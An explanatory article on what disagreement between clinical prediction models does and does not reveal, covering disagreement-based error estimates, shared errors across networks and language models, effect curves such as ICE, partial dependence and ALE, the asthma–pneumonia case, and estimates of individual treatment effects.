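q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

Now suppose that a share q of these patients also have the outcome. A randomly chosen network is wrong about a randomly chosen patient if it votes yes and the patient doesn't have the outcome, or it votes no and the patient does. The probability of an error is again q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q. If q is 30%, both the disagreement rate and the error rate are 42%.

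The condition is that the share of yes votes must itself be a calibrated probability. Among patients who get yes votes from 30% of the networks, 30% must have the outcome, and likewise for every other share. If the outcome rate is r instead of q, the error rate exceeds the disagreement rate by

(r − q)(1 − 2q)

This difference can be positive or negative, so errors in one group of patients can cancel errors in another. Jiang and colleagues prove that the overall gap can't be larger than a measure of the pool's miscalibration. For the photographs, this limit was between 4 and 10 percentage points, and the actual gap was between 1 and 3.

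The equality holds only on average. For many individual images, the networks disagreed much more or much less often than they were wrong. A disagreement rate of 42% for one patient therefore does not mean the prediction has a 42% chance of being wrong.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the method is circular. Checking whether the votes are calibrated on new data requires the true outcomes, and anyone who has those can calculate the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version after reading a draft of the criticism, though they suggest calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

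Kirsch and Gal also tested that assumption with 25 networks. Calibration got worse as disagreement increased, even on images like those in the training set, and it was worse overall on images from a different source. The assumption therefore tends to fail in the cases where people would most want to know the error rate.

Their other objection is that the disagreement rate mixes uncertainty from chance in which patients have the outcome with uncertainty from ignorance, which more data or a better model could reduce. A single model that predicts a 30% risk already implies a disagreement rate of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. Kirsch and Gal concede that error rose almost linearly with disagreement in their own experiments, and they regard this as a real pattern that the calibration argument doesn't explain.

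### Why low clinical thresholds break the equality

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 15% risk, and a clinic flags everyone at 10% or more. A hundred good models might all predict between 12% and 18% for these patients, so every model flags every patient and the disagreement rate is zero. But about 150 of the patients will have the outcome, so about 850 of the flags are false alarms and the error rate is about 85%.

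Even if the models in this example are perfectly calibrated, the share that votes yes is not a calibrated estimate of risk, because all of them vote yes and only 15% of the patients have the outcome. Applying a threshold turns a 15% risk into a yes and discards the information that would have predicted the false alarms.

In the clot study by Yusufujiang and colleagues, two models flagged every patient at the 2% threshold, so they never disagreed. However, 81% of their flags were false alarms.

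Most of these false alarms are intentional. A 10% threshold implies that finding one true case is worth up to nine unnecessary tests or treatments. The plain error rate counts false alarms and missed cases equally, so it isn't the right measure of such a model. To estimate the number of false alarms before the outcomes are known, a hospital can subtract each flagged patient's predicted risk from 1 and add up the results. For the 1,000 patients above, a calibrated model would give about 850. This estimate also depends on calibration, but of the predicted risks rather than the votes.

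Even a 50% threshold wouldn't restore the equality for most prognostic models. If every model correctly gives a group of patients a 60% risk, they all predict the event for the whole group and are wrong for 40% of it. The equality is more likely to hold in image recognition, where the image usually determines the answer and most errors come from the models.

### 1,500 networks for medical images

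Lockfisch and colleagues studied disagreement between networks on five kinds of medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cell images, breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays and OCT scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. For each kind, they trained four types of network with 50 random seeds each, or 1,000 networks in all. They trained another 500 to test the effect of network size. Within each batch of 50, only the starting weights of the last layer differed.

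Accuracy varied by up to 16 percentage points within a batch, but the widest gap occurred on a test set of only 156 breast ultrasounds. Lockfisch and colleagues compared confidence intervals, a conservative method, and found that all but two of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their batch. A stricter test, which checks whether two networks err on the same images, distinguished many more of them. For one type of network on CT scans, only 12% of the alternatives were indistinguishable from the best network on the test set, although choosing the best of 50 as the reference exaggerates such differences.

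To measure stability for one image, they calculated adjusted pairwise prediction agreement. If n꜀ of M networks choose diagnosis c, the share of network pairs that agree is

PPA = Σ n꜀(n꜀ − 1) / [M(M − 1)]

The adjusted version rescales this to run from 0, when the votes are spread as evenly as possible, to 1, when all the networks agree:

APPA = (PPA − PPAₘᵢₙ) / (1 − PPAₘᵢₙ)

Suppose 40 of 50 networks call a tumour benign and 10 call it malignant. The share of pairs of networks that agree is 0.67, and the minimum possible share is 0.49, which occurs with a 25–25 split. The adjusted agreement is therefore 0.36.

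Lockfisch and colleagues call an image unstable if its adjusted agreement is below 1. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% (blood cells) to 50% (breast ultrasounds), depending on the task and the type of network. These figures are high partly because an image counts as unstable even if only one network out of 50 disagrees. Two randomly chosen networks from the breast ultrasound batch disagreed on only about 11% of images.

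The study reports accuracy and pairwise agreement separately, so readers can check whether disagreement equals error. The figures below are for EfficientNetB2, one of the four network types.

| Images | Average error rate | Disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Abdominal CT | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Breast ultrasound | 11.5% | 10.6% |
| OCT | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| Chest X-ray | at least 16.4% | 2.7% |

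The equality roughly holds for breast ultrasounds but fails badly for X-rays, where even the best of the 50 networks got about 16.4% of diagnoses wrong. The formula for two classifiers implies that a typical pair of X-ray networks was wrong together about 15% of the time. Someone estimating error from disagreement would have ranked these networks as the second most reliable in the table, when they were the least accurate.

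One possible cause is the X-ray training labels, some of which were marked "uncertain". Lockfisch and colleagues followed a common rule that converts uncertain labels to positive for three findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and to negative for the others. Every network learned from these converted labels, so if the rule was wrong for many patients, it would have pushed all the networks towards the same mistakes.

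They also tested groups of two, five and ten networks that gave a diagnosis only if every member agreed, and otherwise abstained. Larger groups abstained more often, but their diagnoses were more often correct. In most tasks, their diagnoses also changed less when another group of the same size read the images.

The main exceptions were two types of network on breast ultrasounds. One was ResNet50, whose stability fell from 90.0% for single networks to 87.9% for groups of ten. The drop may reflect how abstentions by the second group were counted, because two unanimous groups of ten would hardly ever give opposite diagnoses.

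Requiring unanimity removes errors that only some of the networks make. If half of all networks misread an image, the chance that ten randomly chosen networks all misread it is about 0.1%. If 90% misread it, the chance is 35%. If all of them misread it, the chance is 100%, which is why abstention didn't help with the X-rays that every network got wrong. *LLMs as a Jury*, a 2026 paper on language models, calls the share of cases where all models choose the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect those errors.

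On the X-rays, replacing a small network with a larger one barely affected accuracy, but 5.2% of cases switched between stable and unstable. A hospital that upgrades its model may therefore see the same overall figures while different patients get unstable predictions.

The models in each batch of this study had nearly identical designs, data and initial training, so their agreement is weak evidence that a diagnosis is right. A random forest and a neural network would probably share fewer errors, but how many fewer would have to be measured.

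### The argument from agreement to reliability

Several medical studies treat agreement between models as evidence that they are right. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* describes high agreement as a sign of robust and reliable predictions. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), which tested chest X-ray diagnosis, argues that requiring several independent models to concur makes the results more trustworthy. Spelled out, the argument is:

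1. Each model is usually right about patients like this one.
2. Neither model learned from the other.
3. Models that learn separately make independent errors.
4. The models agree about this patient.
5. So the prediction is very probably right.

If two yes/no models are each wrong on 10% of patients and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of patients and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. They are then wrong on only 1.2% of the patients they agree on.

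Premise 1 can fail for a particular group even when a model is accurate overall. A model that is correct for 90% of all patients may be correct for only 30% of those with a rare condition. When two such models agree on a patient with that condition, they are wrong about 84% of the time, even if their errors within the group are independent. Premise 1 also fails for patients flagged at a low threshold, because most of those flags are false alarms.

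The argument depends most on premise 3. Training models independently does not guarantee that their errors are statistically independent. Suppose the two models with 10% error rates differ on 8% of patients, instead of the 18% expected if their errors were independent. By the formula above, both are wrong about 6% of patients, so when they agree, they are wrong 6.5% of the time (6 out of 92). That is lower than the 10% error rate of either model alone, but well above the 1.2% expected if their errors were independent.

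Among models of the same accuracy, those that agree more often share more of their errors. If two models never differed, they would share all their errors, and their agreement about a patient would add no information. A high agreement rate can't show that models are reliable unless someone has also measured their accuracy.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers tested the same premise in the 1980s. Some safety systems ran several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and used the majority answer. Engineers calculated these systems' reliability by assuming that the versions would fail independently.

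For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

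Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded in more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults found in a first analysis occurred in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer because of rounding. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The instructions were clear on these points, so the programmers seem to have made the same mistakes because parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

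Knight and Leveson stress that they studied one small program, and that using several versions may still be worthwhile. Their result shows that the benefit can be much smaller than calculated by assuming that versions fail independently. They also point out that some earlier experiments counted an answer as correct whenever two versions agreed, so those experiments could have missed errors that both versions made.

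In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish whether programs that almost never fail do so independently, and that nobody should simply assume they do. Clinical models are easier to check because they make many more errors, so a hospital can count how often two models are wrong together.

### Shared records and labels

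Two clinical models trained on the same records have more in common than the students' programs did. If unusually many patients in a small group died by chance, both models may overestimate that group's risk. If the records leave out an important risk factor, neither model can use it. The language models in the aneurysm study by Narayan and colleagues had the same problem.

Errors in the labels are harder to detect. Suppose 10% of a group of patients have a clot but doctors diagnose only four out of five of them, so the records show 8%. A random forest and a neural network could both predict 8% and pass a calibration check on held-out patients, because those patients' labels have the same gap. Differences in treatment can also mislead both models. For example, if pneumonia patients with asthma are treated faster and so die less often, asthma can look protective.

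Direct evidence on forests and networks is limited. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model to predict California house prices from the same data. Every pair of models had positively correlated errors. The correlation was strong between a random forest and XGBoost, and between two neural networks.

A positive correlation between errors doesn't necessarily mean that the models share a flaw. If a house sells for far more than similar houses, every sensible model will predict too low a price. Medical outcomes are often even less predictable. In the 400-patient clinic, the errors that models A and B make in estimating the true risks are uncorrelated. But when their errors are measured against the actual outcomes, the correlation is 0.98, because almost all of that error comes from random variation in which patients have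 the outcome. A test of premise 3 on clinical data needs to separate this variation from errors in estimating the risk.

### Correlated errors between language models

The largest recent studies of shared errors are about language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

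When two models are both wrong, they can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The measure is also uninformative for yes/no predictions, where two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The relevant figure for those predictions is how often both models are wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap is due to difficult questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that difficulty explained little of the trend. When *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) used a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, much of the extra correlation disappeared and some became slightly negative. Its data included random forests that predicted income from census records, so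 the result isn't limited to language models.

The adjustment for difficulty may not matter much to a doctor. If most models get a hard case wrong, their agreement is misleading whether or not difficulty explains it, and the doctor usually doesn't know in advance which cases are hard. The adjustment can also hide shared flaws, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models get a question wrong because of the same bad training data, the question will be counted as hard.

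Medical tests have found many shared errors too. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and combined some of them into four groups of three. Without reference material, all three members of a group chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9% of questions. The 34 models were wrong about 26.5% of the time. If three models with that error rate made errors independently, they would choose the same wrong answer on at most about 1.9% of questions. On average, majority voting was no more accurate than the best member of the group.

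Asking one model the same question repeatedly was no better at revealing errors. Consistency, where 100% means the same answer every time, averaged 95% for correct answers and 88% for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic. All seven failed on 11 cases. If the systems had failed independently at the same rates, all seven would have failed on about six. On one hip X-ray, they all missed the same second fracture. Doctors chose cases they expected to mislead AI systems, so shared failures are probably less common in ordinary practice.

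In a smaller test, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, every model that missed a question about the smallest human chromosome gave the same wrong answer, chromosome 22. The correct answer is 21, but the chromosomes were numbered when geneticists thought 22 was smaller. The finding is tentative because the analysis of shared errors covers only five questions.

By contrast, one study, *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, reports a kappa of almost exactly zero for two pairs of models and interprets this as independent reasoning. But the paper describes the statistic first as agreement on wrong answers and then as agreement on correct ones, so it's unclear what the result means.

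These studies make premise 3 implausible as a general rule, but they don't show how many errors a particular forest and network share. Language models learn from much of the same text, while a forest and a network may train on all the same patient records but learn from them in different ways.

### Measuring reliability where models agree

A hospital can measure how accurate the forest and the network are when they agree, rather than assume that their errors are independent. To do this, it compares predicted risks with the observed outcome rate among held-out patients to whom both models give similar risks.

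Models A and B each pass an ordinary calibration check in the 400-patient clinic, but this one would show that both models' predictions are five points too high for patients with neither feature and five points too low for patients with both.

This check needs enough patients at each level of risk, and it can't detect errors in the labels. To find those, specialists would have to re-examine a sample of the patients, including some on whom the models agree, without seeing the original diagnoses or the models' predictions.

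## When models disagree about the effect of a risk factor

Doctors often want to know how much a risk factor contributes to a patient's risk. A model's estimated effect of an input is the change in its predicted risk when that input changes and the rest of the patient profile stays fixed. If f(x, r) is the predicted risk for a patient with value x for the input and values r for everything else, the estimated effect of moving from u to v is

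f(v, r) − f(u, r)

In the invented clinic with 400 patients, feature 1 raises only model A's prediction and feature 2 raises only model B's, each by 10 percentage points. The observed outcome rate rises by 10 points with either feature, so each model captures the effect of one feature and misses the effect of the other, although they perform equally well overall.

A logistic regression gives each input a weight, called a coefficient, that is the same for every patient. The input's estimated effect is the resulting change in predicted risk, which also depends on the patient's other characteristics. A random forest has no coefficients, so a hospital comparing it with a regression has to compare changes in predicted risk.

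A variable-importance score measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input across all patients. It usually doesn't show whether the input raises or lowers risk, and it can be tiny for an input with a large effect. If a rare condition adds 50 points to the risk of 10 patients in 5,000, ignoring the condition would barely change the model's overall accuracy. The score also depends on how the software calculates it. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that when inputs are highly correlated, scores that respect the correlation and scores that ignore it often differ drastically.

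The causal effect of a risk factor is how much a patient's risk would change if someone changed that factor. A high level of blood urea nitrogen, a kidney marker, can come from kidney damage, heart failure or bleeding in the gut, and a model's estimated effect for urea may reflect all three. Dialysis would lower the urea without stopping the bleeding.

### Three kinds of effect curve

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting one curve per patient, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. For patient i, whose other values are rᵢ, the curve is

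ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, rᵢ)

The estimated effect of moving from u to v is the difference in the curve's height between those two points. The older partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves for all n patients:

PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, rᵢ)

A partial dependence curve averages a model's predictions over all patients, so it can hide opposite effects. In one simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, an input raised the outcome in about half of the cases and lowered it in the rest. The fitted model captured both patterns, but its partial dependence curve was nearly flat. They also trained a random forest to predict diabetes in 332 people. On average, the predicted risk rose with the thickness of a skin fold on the upper arm, but for many people with thick folds it stayed flat. Two models can therefore have the same partial dependence curve and disagree about the effect for almost every patient.

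Both kinds of curve can fail when inputs are correlated, because the software changes one input without checking whether the resulting patient could exist. Urea usually rises with creatinine, another kidney marker. To calculate partial dependence at a urea level of 100, the software gives every patient that level, including those with normal creatinine. If the training data contain hardly any patients with that combination, the average includes many predictions that are little better than guesses.

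*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) simulated 200 cases in which two inputs were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². A decision tree's partial dependence curve was far too high at low values of x₁ because it included predictions for cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂, which never occurred in the data. Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained 50 neural networks, each on new data. The networks predicted almost as accurately as the noise allowed, yet many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Two good models can therefore seem to disagree about a risk factor when they differ only in their predictions for combinations of inputs that no patient has.

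Averaging the predictions only for patients whose actual value is close to x mixes the effect of a risk factor with the effects of correlated ones. Patients with high urea also tend to have high creatinine, so the curve would rise with urea even if the model used only creatinine.

Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages small changes in predicted risk:

1. Divide the range of the input into K intervals with about the same number of patients in each. Call the boundaries z₀, z₁, …, z_K.
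2. For each patient in an interval, predict the risk with the input at the upper boundary and again at the lower boundary, keeping the patient's other values fixed. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains x.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over all patients is zero.

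If interval k contains nₖ patients and x falls in interval k(x), the result is

ALE(x) = Σₖ₌₁^k(x) (1/nₖ) Σ_{i in interval k} [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − constant

ALE moves each patient's value only within its own interval, so the profiles stay realistic. In both of Apley's simulations, the ALE curves were close to the true effects. However, an ALE curve adds up small changes in prediction from different patients, so its rise from low to high urea may not match the change the model would predict for any single patient.

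ALE doesn't solve the problem of strong interactions either. Suppose a model's output is x₁ × x₂, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, while the ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1), which is U-shaped if ρ is positive. Apley considers neither curve clearly more meaningful and recommends examining the two inputs together.

### A kidney marker beyond the training range

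In an invented example, a hospital trains a random forest and a neural network on 5,000 patients, whose urea levels range from 5 to 100 mg/dL. For one patient with a level of 40 mg/dL, the staff vary the urea value and keep every other input the same.

| Urea (mg/dL) | Forest | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (actual value) | 15% | 14% |
| 60 | 18% | 18% |
| 80 | 24% | 23% |
| 100 (highest training value) | 27% | 29% |
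| 120 | 27% | 35% |
| 150 | 27% | 46% |

Between urea levels of 40 and 80, both models estimate an effect of 9 points. Between 100 and 150, the forest estimates no effect and the network estimates 17 points. If the hospital treats at a predicted risk of 30%, it would treat a patient with these values and a urea level of 120 if it used the network, but not if it used the forest.

Any forest's prediction stays constant beyond the highest training value, so the forest's flat line above 100 isn't evidence that urea stops mattering there. The network's prediction keeps rising because it continues a trend from lower levels, and that rise is no better supported. The models agree closely wherever the hospital has data, so their disagreement above 100 doesn't cast doubt on their estimates between 40 and 80. It does show that the hospital shouldn't rely on either model for a patient with a level of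 150.

A forest's predictions aren't always flat in regions without data. Goldstein and colleagues simulated two inputs that each took positive and negative values but were never both positive. In the empty region where both would be positive, a forest's predictions still rose with the first input, following the pattern it had learned from other cases. Checking the range of each input separately would have missed this extrapolation, because both values were within their usual ranges.

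### Checks before treating a gap as fragility

An estimated effect is fragile if it changes when the hospital switches to another reasonable model. A gap between two models' curves is evidence of fragility only where the data could have shown which curve was right, so the hospital should check three things before calling the effect fragile.

The first is data support. Goldstein and colleagues recommend marking each patient's actual value on their ICE curve, which shows how far the rest of the curve is from real data. Knowing how the database records values also helps. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used hospital records that coded both normal and missing values as zero. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to these records and found that 91% of patients had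 a recorded heart rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120, so a curve through that range describes no patients. Most patients also had a urea level of zero, so moving from 0 to 10 on the curve mainly changes whether the record contains an abnormal result, and is weak evidence about kidney function.

The second cause of disagreement is correlation between inputs. Suppose that urea and creatinine, once rescaled, are equal in every real patient. One model adds 0.5 × urea + 0.5 × creatinine to a patient's log-odds, and another adds 1.5 × urea − 0.5 × creatinine. Their predictions are identical for every real patient, but the estimated effect of creatinine is positive in the first model and negative in the second. Raising both markers by one unit adds 1 to the log-odds in both models. The hospital should therefore change correlated inputs together and see whether the difference in estimated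 effects disappears.

Sometimes one input can't change alone even in principle. The pneumonia records included a count of how many of ten diseases each patient had, and asthma was one of the ten. If we remove a patient's asthma without lowering the count, either the patient now has another of the diseases instead or the record contradicts itself.

The third is interactions. If two average curves differ, the hospital can colour the ICE curves by a second input, such as age, to see whether the models differ for everyone or only for some patients. Noise can look like an interaction, so Goldstein and colleagues suggest simulating 19 datasets without the interaction, refitting the model to each, and hiding the real plot among the 19 simulated ones. If there is no interaction, a viewer has a 5% chance of picking out the real plot. When they tried this with a neural network that predicted wine ratings,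 the real plot barely stood out.

If a gap remains after these checks, the hospital should compare it with the variation between refits of each model, as it would for a gap between predictions.

### Opposite signs, different sizes and different routes

When two models give a risk factor opposite signs, a doctor can't tell a patient whether the factor is associated with higher or lower risk. Correlated inputs are a likely cause, as with creatinine above. If changing the correlated inputs together doesn't remove the conflict, the next things to check for are an interaction or a shortage of patients with the risk factor.

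If two models agree on the sign of an effect but not its size, the hospital should check their calibration. Model C, which doubles all of model A's predictions, also doubles the effect of feature 1 from 10 points to 20, and recalibrating C removes the difference. A penalty that shrinks a regression's weights can also make its effects smaller. In the clot study, Yusufujiang and colleagues plotted ICE curves for all five models. D-dimer and the presence of a likely alternative diagnosis were the most important inputs in every model, but the curves for the random forest and the support vector machine differed from the rest. Those two models were also the clearly miscalibrated ones, so we can't tell from the study how much of the difference would remain after recalibration.

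Two models can also make the same prediction from different inputs. In the 400-patient clinic, A and B both predict 20% for patients with both features, but A uses only feature 1 and B only feature 2. If a laboratory error removes feature 1 from a patient's record, A's prediction falls to 10% and B's stays at 20%, which no one could have foreseen by comparing the original predictions.

Apicella and colleagues looked for this pattern in their pools of 100 networks. For pairs of networks that gave the same answer for a case, they scored how relevant each input was to each network's answer and measured how many of the top-scoring inputs the two networks shared. On tabular data, networks with different initial weights usually shared fewer top inputs than networks that differed only in the order of the training data or in dropout. The differences were smaller on images. These scores are indirect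 evidence, since two networks with different scores don't necessarily work in different ways.

Models can agree on most decisions even when their scoring rules differ considerably. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined a pool of models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups of people. Two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, even though the models' weights varied significantly. The models made largely the same errors, so their agreement was weak evidence that the predictions were right. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) likewise cautions that disagreement between predictions is an unreliable guide to disagreement between explanations.

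### Model class reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much importance an input can have across a whole Rashomon set. They start with a single model's reliance on the input:

MR = (average error after scrambling the input) / (average error before)

Scrambling an input means shuffling its values among patients, which breaks its link to the outcome. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling doesn't change the model's error, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among models in the Rashomon set.

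In the clinic, model A has a Brier score of 0.125. Scrambling feature 1 raises it to 0.130, so A's reliance on feature 1, the ratio of the two scores, is 1.04. Its reliance on feature 2 is 1. Model B's reliance is 1 on feature 1 and 1.04 on feature 2. Among all models that add a fixed number of percentage points for each feature and have a Brier score no worse than A's, reliance on feature 1 ranges from 1, for model B, to 1.08, for a model that predicts 0% with neither feature, 20% with only feature 1, 10% with only feature 2 and 30% with both. The ratios are close to 1 because most of the Brier score comes from chance variation in which patients have the outcome.

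If the top of the range is low, no good model in the set relies much on the input, so a hospital could stop collecting it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model relies heavily on the input, and the hospital should measure it carefully. The clinic's range starts at 1, so a good model need not rely on feature 1, even though the outcome rate is 10 points higher when feature 1 is present.

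Removing an input and refitting the model tests whether the other inputs can replace it, not how much the original model relied on it. If a hospital removes urea, the refitted model may use creatinine instead and perform just as well, even if the original relied heavily on urea.

Fisher and colleagues show how to calculate the range for linear models and certain more flexible ones, but describe doing so for neural networks as an open problem. A hospital can still measure how much each model in an empirical set of refitted forests and networks relies on the risk factor. The resulting range may be too narrow, as with other measures based on such a set.

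The method can also help with a commercial model whose workings are secret. Fisher and colleagues used it to study COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They examined the range of models that could predict COMPAS scores well and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the main factors in the score. Their conclusion assumes that at least one model in the range relied on those factors as much as COMPAS did.

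### When explanation methods disagree

Two explanations of the same model can conflict. For the model x₁ × x₂ above, partial dependence shows no effect of x₁, while ALE shows a curve. Both methods use the same predictions, so the conflict comes entirely from what each one averages. Retraining the model or collecting more patients won't resolve it. The hospital has to decide which average it needs.

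*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between models and conflicts between methods from a third problem, in which the same method gives different results when the same analysis is rerun. SHAP divides a prediction among a patient's inputs. It can take typical values for those inputs from a random sample of other patients, so its results can change with the sample. A rerun may also retrain the model, which adds another source of variation.

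Anyone comparing a random forest with a neural network should use the same explanation method and the same comparison patients for both. Running the method several times on each model, without retraining it, shows how much of the difference between their explanations could come from the method.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients who were safe to treat at home. As part of this project, Cooper and colleagues used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients, including a neural network, a logistic regression and a method that learns if-then rules, and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. Across a wide range of cut-offs for selecting low-risk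 patients, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

Caruana and colleagues later reported that, in one of the project's datasets, the rule-learning method had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care they needed.

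The logistic regression had learned the same pattern. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the same 9,847 patients, and it learned the pattern too. This model adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs. Nobody observed the pattern directly in the project's neural networks. Caruana and colleagues wrote that the networks had "certainly" learned it, but Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, wrote "probably".

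On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team judged them too risky to use on patients. The team knew of several ways to correct the asthma effect, but worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. The newer model's curves later showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these effects have a similar explanation.

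Comparing different types of model would not have exposed the problem. Suppose that 6% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients, and that 20% of the patients with asthma would die if treated at home. A random forest, a neural network and a regression could all predict 6% for the patients with asthma and 11% for the others. They would agree on the sign and size of asthma's effect, and they would pass a calibration check, because the held-out patients with asthma also received intensive care. The estimate could also be based on many patients, since the problem isn't caused by a small sample.

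Repairing the model takes medical knowledge that the records don't contain. In a regression, a modeller can change the weight for asthma from negative to zero or a positive number, but the data can't show which positive number is right. Deleting asthma from the inputs and retraining may not be enough, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing, which is also in the records.

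Whether the original model needs repair depends on how it is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers it a good model for a health insurer, which needs to know how many patients will die under the care they normally receive. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the patient's risk at home, but every patient in Cooper and colleagues' data was in hospital.

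## When models disagree about who benefits from a treatment

A randomised trial avoids the problem in the pneumonia records because chance decides who gets the treatment. If treated patients with asthma do better than untreated ones, it can't be because doctors chose to treat the patients they expected to do well. Trials therefore provide the best data for working out which patients a treatment helps. Even with trial data, different methods often lead to opposite recommendations for the same patient.

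### Potential outcomes

Every patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. If 1 stands for death and 0 for survival, the treatment's effect is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the treatment would save the patient's life, +1 if it would kill them and 0 if it would make no difference. Nobody can observe this effect, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. When a treated patient survives, the doctor can't tell whether they would have survived anyway.

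A trial can instead estimate the individualized treatment effect (ITE), the difference in risk for patients with the same profile x:

ITE(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x)

Because of randomisation, the first term equals the death rate among treated patients with that profile, and the second equals the rate among untreated ones. A negative value means the treatment lowers the risk. An individualized treatment rule assigns treatment based on these estimates, usually to everyone whose estimated effect is below zero.

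Despite its name, the individual treatment effect (ITE) describes a group. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with the same profile would die without a treatment and 18 would die with it, so the ITE is −2 percentage points. The treatment might save two patients and harm nobody, or it might save 20 and kill 18 others. A trial would show the same death rates in both cases.

### How small errors reverse a recommendation

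Treatment effects are often much smaller than the risks they change. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, used two large trials in which aspirin after a stroke reduced the share of patients who were dead or dependent on others by about 1.3 percentage points. An error of one or two percentage points hardly matters to a patient with a 20% risk, but it can be larger than the whole effect of the treatment.

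In this invented example, three models predict one patient's risk of death with and without a treatment.

| Model | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Estimated effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 20% | 18% | −2 points | Treat |
| Neural network | 19% | 20% | +1 point | Don't treat |
| Logistic regression | 25% | 23% | −2 points | Treat |

The forest and the network differ by one point on the first risk and two points on the second, yet they lead to opposite decisions. The regression differs from the forest by five points on both risks, but the differences cancel out, so the two models give the same estimated treatment effect.

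Solano, Van Horn and Jaki (2026), in *Evaluating Predictive Modeling Strategies for Predicting Individual Treatment Effects in Precision Medicine*, give a formula for this when separate models predict the two risks:

MSE of the effect = MSE₁ + MSE₀ − 2 × bias₁ × bias₀

MSE is the mean squared error, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the models that predict risk with and without treatment. If both models are always 3 points too high, the MSE of the estimated effect is 9 + 9 − 18 = 0. If one is always 3 points too high and the other always 3 points too low, it is 9 + 9 + 18 = 36, which means the estimated effect is off by 6 points. The risk predictions are equally accurate in both cases, so you can't tell from their accuracy whether the estimated effect is right.

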